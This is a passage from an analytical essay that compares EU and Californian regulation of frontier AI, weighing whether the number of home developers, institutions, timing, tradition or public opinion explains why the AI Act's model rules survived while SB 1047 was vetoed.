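The last valuation comes from a €3 billion funding round led by the South Korean company Samsung. Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet* reports that Mistral called the round the largest ever for a European technology company. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the previous round. Mistral is building its first data centre in France, and part of the French civil service uses a tool based on its models. By Lindblom's reasoning,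 more European governments should now care what happens to Mistral, and France should care much more than it did in 2023.

Prediction 2, that rules soften as a home developer grows, failed here. The wording of the frontier rules stayed the same, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them.

Inertia is a weak explanation for the prediction's failure, because the EU reopened the law and amended it in dozens of places. The alarm over AI agents in 2026 doesn't explain the outcome either, because the Commission's November 2025 proposal had already left the frontier duties unchanged.

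Mistral's size is a better defence of the prediction. Its valuation of €21 billion, or about $24.5 billion, is a twentieth of what OpenAI was worth a year earlier, so it may still be far too small to block an EU rule. But Mistral helped bring the AI Act close to failure in 2023, when it had about 20 employees, and it's hard to see why it would have less influence with 1,000. Perhaps it no longer minds the duties much, since the five people who worked on compliance in May 2026 were half a percent of its staff. If rules become less of a burden as a developer grows, growth gives it more influence but less reason to use it, and the prediction left out the second effect.

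### When the Californian developer wants rules

In 2026 some Californian developers asked for regulation, which conflicts with the hypothesis's assumption that home developers resist it. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay in which he argued that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios expected the proposal to bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance.

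Amodei went further on 12 September and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, badges and the freedom to publish what they find. He also asked Washington for a waiver from competition law so that rival developers could coordinate on safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei repeated his call in early December (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*).

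Mistral objected within days that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position" by pushing for regulation that would favour them. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports the same view among other European companies and in two governments. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could "clearly see their self-interest" in making everyone behind them slow down. Germany's digital ministry called a halt to AI development unrealistic, given Europe's need for digital sovereignty. The same two governments had defended Mistral and Aleph Alpha in 2023.

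The accusation is partly fair. A competition waiver would let the leading companies agree among themselves on how fast to go, and fixed compliance costs weigh more on a company with less revenue. But a voluntary slowdown by the leaders would help Mistral catch up, and would hurt it only if governments then imposed the same pace on everyone. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted AI development to accelerate but supported putting independent evaluators inside the companies.

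Constantin points out that much of what Amodei described, including adversarial testing and incident reporting, had been binding in the EU since August 2025, and that Amodei's post never mentions Europe. Mistral had been subject to those rules for a year when it objected in September to new rules on terms set by its competitors.

If developers' views depend on whether they lead or follow, the number of developers in a place is a poor guide to the pressure they put on its government. Stigler would have expected the leaders to want rules that their challengers can't afford to comply with. California, which hosts the leaders, might then regulate more, contrary to the hypothesis, while France, which hosts a challenger, might still regulate less. Californian developers also disagree among themselves, as Meta's refusal to sign the code shows.

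So far, neither government has done what its home developer asked. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing, but by December Congress had passed no law requiring it. The Commission began enforcement on time, although Mistral had wanted a pause. It is hard to see much influence from home developers in either outcome, whether toward stricter or looser rules.

European leaders also disagree about whether the EU should try to host frontier developers. In October 2025 Virkkunen announced an initiative with EU-wide competitions to develop frontier models (Virkkunen, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). A year later Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe had more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October essay, "Build or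 surrender", in which Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued against this view. Mensch called leaving frontier models to the US and China "a fundamental mistake". He wrote that Europe already pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, and that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year.

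Von der Leyen's view fits the hypothesis fairly well. A politician who doesn't expect Europe to build frontier models has less reason to limit regulation of the companies that do, and in September she said that the AI Act put the EU in a position to shape global efforts against the risks. But a continent that relies on foreign models also has more to lose if the developers or their government cut off access.

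### The price of regulating foreign companies

In the earlier invented example, retaliation worth about a quarter of foreign developers' costs was enough to turn a legislator against a rule. The real figure is unknown, but the US has applied pressure. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed worries about AI safety as "hand-wringing". Nelson writes in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* that the Trump administration signalled opposition to the AI Act and suggested that it might defend American companies against European regulators. In April the administration announced new tariffs, and von der Leyen warned that the EU might tax large American technology firms if trade talks failed.

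The same month, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice. In a joint statement on trade that August, the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission insisted that its digital laws weren't up for negotiation. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including Mistral. Having a home developer can therefore make a jurisdiction easier to threaten, because a foreign government can retaliate against that developer. Most of these threats, however, were about digital taxes and the EU's rules for online platforms, and the AI Act was a smaller grievance.

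Companies have also withheld products. In June 2024 Apple said it would not release its Apple Intelligence features in the EU that year, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next models that could process images out of the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its main dispute with regulators was over privacy law and the use of Europeans' posts as training data. The licences of later Llama models barred companies based in the EU from using the image-processing features. Europeans lost access to useful products, temporarily or permanently, but neither company named the frontier duties as the cause.

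The most abrupt loss of access came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on national security grounds. A less strict AI Act would not have prevented the ban.

The EU changed no binding frontier rule in response to any of this. The Omnibus left the threshold, the systemic-risk duties, the fines and the dates unchanged. The closest thing to a concession was the withdrawal of the liability directive, which the Commission announced in the same week as Vance's speech. Virkkunen denied that American pressure played any part and said the aim was to reduce bureaucracy for European companies. Her denial is believable, because the member states had shown little enthusiasm for the directive long before Trump took office.

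Foreign influence is more likely to have affected the code of practice. In March 2025, civil society groups complained that its drafters had moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to an optional list. American companies and the US government had pressed for a less demanding code, but so had European industry, and nobody outside the drafting process can say whose objections made a difference. The final code still contains a full safety chapter, and the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic cover many of the same topics.

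## Explanations that do not depend on where developers are based

The EU kept its frontier rules while Mistral's value grew tenfold and the US government threatened retaliation, so the rules probably survived for reasons besides the small number of European developers. Some possible causes compete with the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, because they would have produced the same outcomes wherever the developers were based. Others complement it because they explain, for example, why a legislature took up the subject but not how strictly it regulated the companies.

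### Twenty-seven national laws or one

The EU exists partly to remove trade barriers between its members. If France and Poland each required different tests for the same AI product, a company would have to pass both, so the EU often replaces national rules with a common one. In its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission described the "proper functioning of the internal market" as the law's primary objective. It warned that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, which would split the market and leave companies unsure of their duties. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, for instance, had recommended a five-level system of AI regulation.

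For *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, Krarup and Horst (2023) searched official EU documents from 1977 to 2021 and found about 1,500 that mentioned AI. The number rose from about three a year until 2014 to 529 in 2021. "Single market" appeared in these documents markedly more often than "ethics". After reading 27 of the main texts closely, they concluded that market integration was an overlooked driver of EU AI policy. EU officials saw no conflict between open markets and ethical safeguards, because they expected people who trusted AI products to buy more of them.

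This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Commission would have had to present an AI law as a market measure whatever its real motives were. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Commission relied mainly on Article 114, which covers the internal market. The document counts have the same problem, and they end before anyone proposed rules for frontier models. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, gives both gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights and the fear of diverging national laws as motives for the Act.

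*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that the Act's main effect is to stop member states from legislating. The Act covers nearly all AI systems but imposes substantive duties on only a fraction of them, and member states lose much of their freedom to regulate the rest. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) warned that the proposal could block legitimate national policies in this way. If this is right, the Act is deregulatory for most AI systems, though not for frontier models.

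The single-market explanation explains well why the EU has a law, but not why that law is strict. A common rule can be lenient, and the three governments that asked for a voluntary code in November 2023 also wanted a single EU law. The United States has a similar problem with differing rules across its 50 states, and the House of Representatives responded by voting to ban state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones.

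This explanation competes with the strong form of the hypothesis because it gives the EU a reason to legislate however many developers it hosts. It is compatible with the weak form, which is mostly about the content of the rules. Industries in which Europe is strong provide a way to test this explanation against the strong form. If the EU could legislate only because the affected companies were foreign, we would not expect it to have adopted binding rules for hiring software, lending and machinery, which mostly burden European firms. It adopted those rules in the same law that covers frontier developers, although it later postponed them.

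### The case against economic structure

*Empires of Exceptionalism* (Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, 2024), published by the Brussels think tank ECIPE five weeks after the veto, rejects the economic explanation. It accepts that California's concentration of AI companies is unparalleled, but argues that economic structure alone gives "an untruthful depiction" of why one text failed and the other passed.

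Part of their argument is about competition between European countries. Ireland attracted American internet companies with low taxes and flexible enforcement of privacy rules. France and Germany, they argue, want binding EU laws so that smaller countries such as Ireland, Sweden and Estonia can't do the same with AI. California had no comparable reason to hurry, because doing nothing had no obvious immediate downside.

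The other part is about governments. The EU's highest court can rule whether a member state respects the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights only where there is a link to EU law. The AI Act creates such a link and lets the EU restrain a national government that wants to score its citizens' behaviour or use live facial recognition in public places. This was a practical concern because many member states were dictatorships within living memory.

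Neither part explains the frontier rules very well. Restraining police forces and border agencies has little to do with how OpenAI tests a model. France and Germany led the opposition to strict model rules, but they should have been the strongest supporters if they wanted to bind their neighbours.

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano also don't dismiss economics entirely. They say European industrial planners have a "well-known motive" to slow AI development down so that European companies can catch up with American and Chinese ones, but they don't document it. If that's true, it is a more aggressive version of the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, in which a place with few developers wants to impose costs on foreign ones and is not merely indifferent to those costs. The Yale Review of International Studies' *The Geopolitics of AI Regulation* calls a similar charge of "sour grapes" protectionism flippant,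 because the Act continues a European rights tradition that goes back to 1950. A more concrete objection is that the Act also burdens European manufacturers and banks, which doesn't fit a plan to help European companies catch up.

According to On Think Tanks' *European Centre on the International Political Economy*, ECIPE is rooted in the classical free-trade tradition and examines policies by their costs and benefits. Such an organisation is probably quick to see protectionism in an EU law, so its rejection of a purely economic explanation is somewhat more credible than its claim about slowing rivals. The paper is also careless in places. It describes a Frontier Model Division that legislators had removed from SB 1047 in August, and it calls the AI Act the only binding AI law, although China's rules for generative AI had applied for more than a year.

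### Who can stop a bill

Governor Newsom could block SB 1047 on his own. He vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills that reached him in 2024, or about one in six (CalMatters, 2024). Of those 189, 170 had passed both chambers with more than two thirds of the votes, enough to override a veto, but the legislature hasn't overridden one since 1979. SB 1047 was among the other 19 because it reached two thirds only in the Senate. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, told CalMatters that legislators are "happy to let the governor be the naysayer", which makes it more plausible that some members voted for SB 1047 expecting a veto.

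Vetoes are therefore fairly common in California, but vetoes over policy disagreements, like this one, are less so. By one lobbyist's count, Newsom vetoed only 27% of the 189 rejected bills because he disagreed with the policy. That is about 51 bills, or 4% of those he received. He vetoed most of the others because of their cost, because he thought them unnecessary, or because they intruded on another agency's work.

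In the EU, no single government could have stopped the AI Act. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a law needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. It also needs Parliament's approval. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments, so France, Germany and Italy could not have blocked the model rules on their own, although Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted in November 2023 that their opposition would leave the rules short of a majority there.

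IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* mentions reports that a fourth country, Austria, also had reservations in the weeks before the governments' representatives voted in February 2024. Together the four could have blocked the law. Germany's digital minister dropped his opposition only days before the vote, and all 27 governments approved the text. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act member states give green light to political agreement*, the French economy ministry said France now supported the law "because we have been heard". The governments attached a declaration to the agreement, but the definition of models with systemic risk stayed the same.

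The EU text had to get past more obstacles than SB 1047 did, so counting obstacles would wrongly predict that SB 1047 was more likely to become law. The difference was that Newsom could veto the bill alone at the final stage, whereas a French minister could only bargain for assurances. If the French government had held a similar veto in November 2023, the binding rules for AI models would very probably have disappeared, and EU law would be much closer to California's.

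The institutional explanation therefore complements the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, because institutions affect how much a home developer gains by persuading one government. Separating the two requires a case where a governor has the same veto but no frontier developers to protect. New York was such a case, and Governor Hochul's rewriting of the RAISE Act suggests that the governor's office affects regulation even where the developers are absent.

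American state legislators can also leave a subject to Congress, while European legislators had no higher legislature to leave it to. Representative Zoe Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that AI safety "should be handled at the federal level", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). That option helps to explain why members of Congress opposed a bill that state legislators from the same places supported. It doesn't explain the veto, because Newsom wrote that California might well need to act alone.

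Deference also cannot explain why Congress itself has passed nothing. In *Barreling Towards “Significant Misalignment”*, an undergraduate journal article, Podnar, Marolda and Lund (2025) suggest polarisation and gridlock among other causes. Gridlock should stop the laws that developers want as well as the ones they fear, whereas a Congress protecting home companies would pass the laws they want. The Senate's rejection of the ban on state AI rules fits gridlock better than protection.

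### Rules added to a law already under way

The Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and two years before Mistral was founded. By the time the dispute over frontier models began, the EU institutions had worked on the law for years, and a government trying to defeat the model rules risked losing the rest of the Act. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano call ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment" for European capitals and think it rescued a process that might otherwise have failed.

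SB 1047 contained little besides frontier rules, so Newsom gave up little else by vetoing it. He could also point to the other AI bills he had just signed. In the veto message, he added that state agencies were studying the threats AI could pose to California's critical infrastructure.

Rajan (2025), an economist and former head of India's central bank, argues in *AI regulation tradeoffs* that the United States waits to regulate an industry until it is large enough to matter, by which point it can shape its own rules. His example is cryptocurrency, whose companies had the money and lobbyists to win over politicians. In his account, Europe acts while a sector is "still small and its voice barely audible", and established companies that feel threatened by the sector push for caution.

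For frontier AI, this explanation largely restates the home-jurisdiction hypothesis. The industry was small in 2023 only if one excludes companies based outside Europe. Google and Microsoft were enormous, and OpenAI's chief executive was touring European capitals. The point about established companies doesn't fit either, since executives of established European companies signed the 2023 open letter against Parliament's model rules.

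The narrower argument, that the model rules survived because they were part of a larger law, does compete with the home-jurisdiction hypothesis. It would apply even if Europe had hosted several large developers, though they might then have fought the rules harder. In 2025 the Commission gave up the EU's separate AI liability directive, even though Europe had few frontier developers to protect. Under the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, the directive should have survived. Its failure makes more sense if a separate proposal is easier to abandon. Still, being part of a larger law seems to help without being necessary, since SB 53 was also a separate bill and became law in the state that hosts the most developers.

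Timing also doesn't explain why Parliament added binding duties for models. It could have finished the original law without them, and the Act would have passed sooner.

### Regulatory tradition

A common explanation is that Europeans regulate before harm occurs and Americans afterwards. Chhangani and Kumar (2025), in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, contrast the EU's tradition of binding digital rules with both American parties' preference for voluntary frameworks. They also list economic structure and geopolitical position as causes, so they don't treat tradition as a sufficient explanation.

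The best evidence for regulatory tradition as an explanation is the Act's design. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace its structure to four decades of EU product-safety law. Manufacturers of toys, machinery and medical devices already had to show that a product met common requirements before they sold it, and the Commission's proposal extended this approach to high-risk AI. A duty to test and document a frontier model would have looked familiar to an EU official.

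Fundamental rights are a more disputed part of the explanation. A book chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*, lists protecting EU values as one aim, alongside a single market and the advantage of legislating first. *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) questions how much rights explain. It traces the EU–US divide in data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation to history and institutions. Frontier developers aren't the main companies affected in healthcare and employment, so a divide in those fields is hard to attribute to where the developers are based and more likely reflects tradition or institutions.

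But tradition changes slowly, so it does not easily explain why France reversed its position on model rules within about a year. California's legislature also passed SB 1047, whose requirement for testing before release is as precautionary as anything in the AI Act's model chapter. If American tradition were strong enough to decide the outcome, the bill should have failed long before it reached the governor.

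### What the public thinks

If the two laws reflected different public attitudes, surveys should show those differences. Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, presented one of the few direct comparisons in June 2026. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026), his institute surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military and police uses of AI. If evenly divided, the sample included about 1,000 people per country, enough to reveal a large gap.

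Germans and Americans gave broadly similar answers. Both rated most uses of AI above the midpoint of a seven-point acceptance scale, but were wary of weapons that select and kill people without human control. People's general view of AI predicted their support better than the particular use did, and perceived benefit mattered more than nationality. The clearest difference was that Germans were somewhat less convinced that technology brings a country wealth, influence and security. Even on that question, Germany came just behind Taiwan, China and the United States, and ahead of the other European countries in the survey.

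These results are only indirect evidence against a purely cultural explanation. Accepting police use of AI isn't the same as opposing rules for the companies that build it, and Germany can't represent all 27 EU countries. The survey also came after both decisions, and attitudes may have changed since 2023. Still, the April 2024 poll showing majority support for SB 1047 is also evidence against a purely cultural explanation, so public hostility to AI rules is an unlikely reason for the veto.

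Jungherr thinks the more important gap is between elites and everyone else. He described Washington's enthusiasm for AI as led by industry, and officials in Brussels and Berlin as more comfortable with rules that shield established European companies. Companies are therefore still part of the explanation. Officials who spend their careers among successful software firms may come to see regulation differently from those who spend theirs among carmakers. If so, part of what looks like regulatory culture is a long-run effect of which industries a place hosts, and the two explanations are complementary.

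Studying officials who move between jurisdictions could help to separate the effect of culture from the effect of where developers are based. If regulators kept their old attitudes after moving to a jurisdiction with a very different mix of companies, culture would be the better explanation. Nobody seems to have studied this for AI.

### Opposition to the text

Perhaps SB 1047 failed because of what it required, and would have failed anywhere. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano point out that it dealt only with extreme disasters, so its benefits were uncertain, while the AI Act covers a wide range of everyday uses. They also object that a developer could have faced claims under SB 1047 as well as under existing negligence and product-liability law. They argue that such overlaps are often deliberate in the EU, because they push national legal systems closer together, but are just a defect in an American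 state.

Opponents' statements don't clearly separate objections to SB 1047's text from concerns about California's economy. The eight California Democrats in Congress who asked for a veto raised both when they warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm that had fought the bill, thanked Newsom for siding with "California Dynamism" and economic growth, but Newsom's own objections were nearly all to the text.

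Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later is more informative. Most of the same companies were still in the state, and the main difference was that the new bill lacked the earlier one's heaviest duties, so the content clearly mattered. This is consistent with the weak form of the hypothesis, which predicts that a host will accept light rules and reject heavy ones.

If opposition depends on what a bill says rather than on where developers are based, strict bills should also be weakened or dropped in places with few developers, and they have been. New York's original RAISE Act had a release ban like SB 1047's, and Governor Hochul had it removed. The EU dropped its liability directive, and its negotiators never went as far as SB 1047's shutdown requirement. New York is an imperfect test because its governor could copy California's law, but these cases suggest that SB 1047's toughest provisions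 would have been hard to pass almost anywhere.

The legislative text explains the politicians' decisions better than the companies' opposition. The AI Act had no release ban of that kind and no shutdown requirement, yet Mistral's co-founder still warned that it could kill the company. A better test would be whether a Californian governor would sign a bill with the AI Act's duties on model providers and turnover-based fines. SB 53 is the closest case so far, but its duties and penalties are much lighter.
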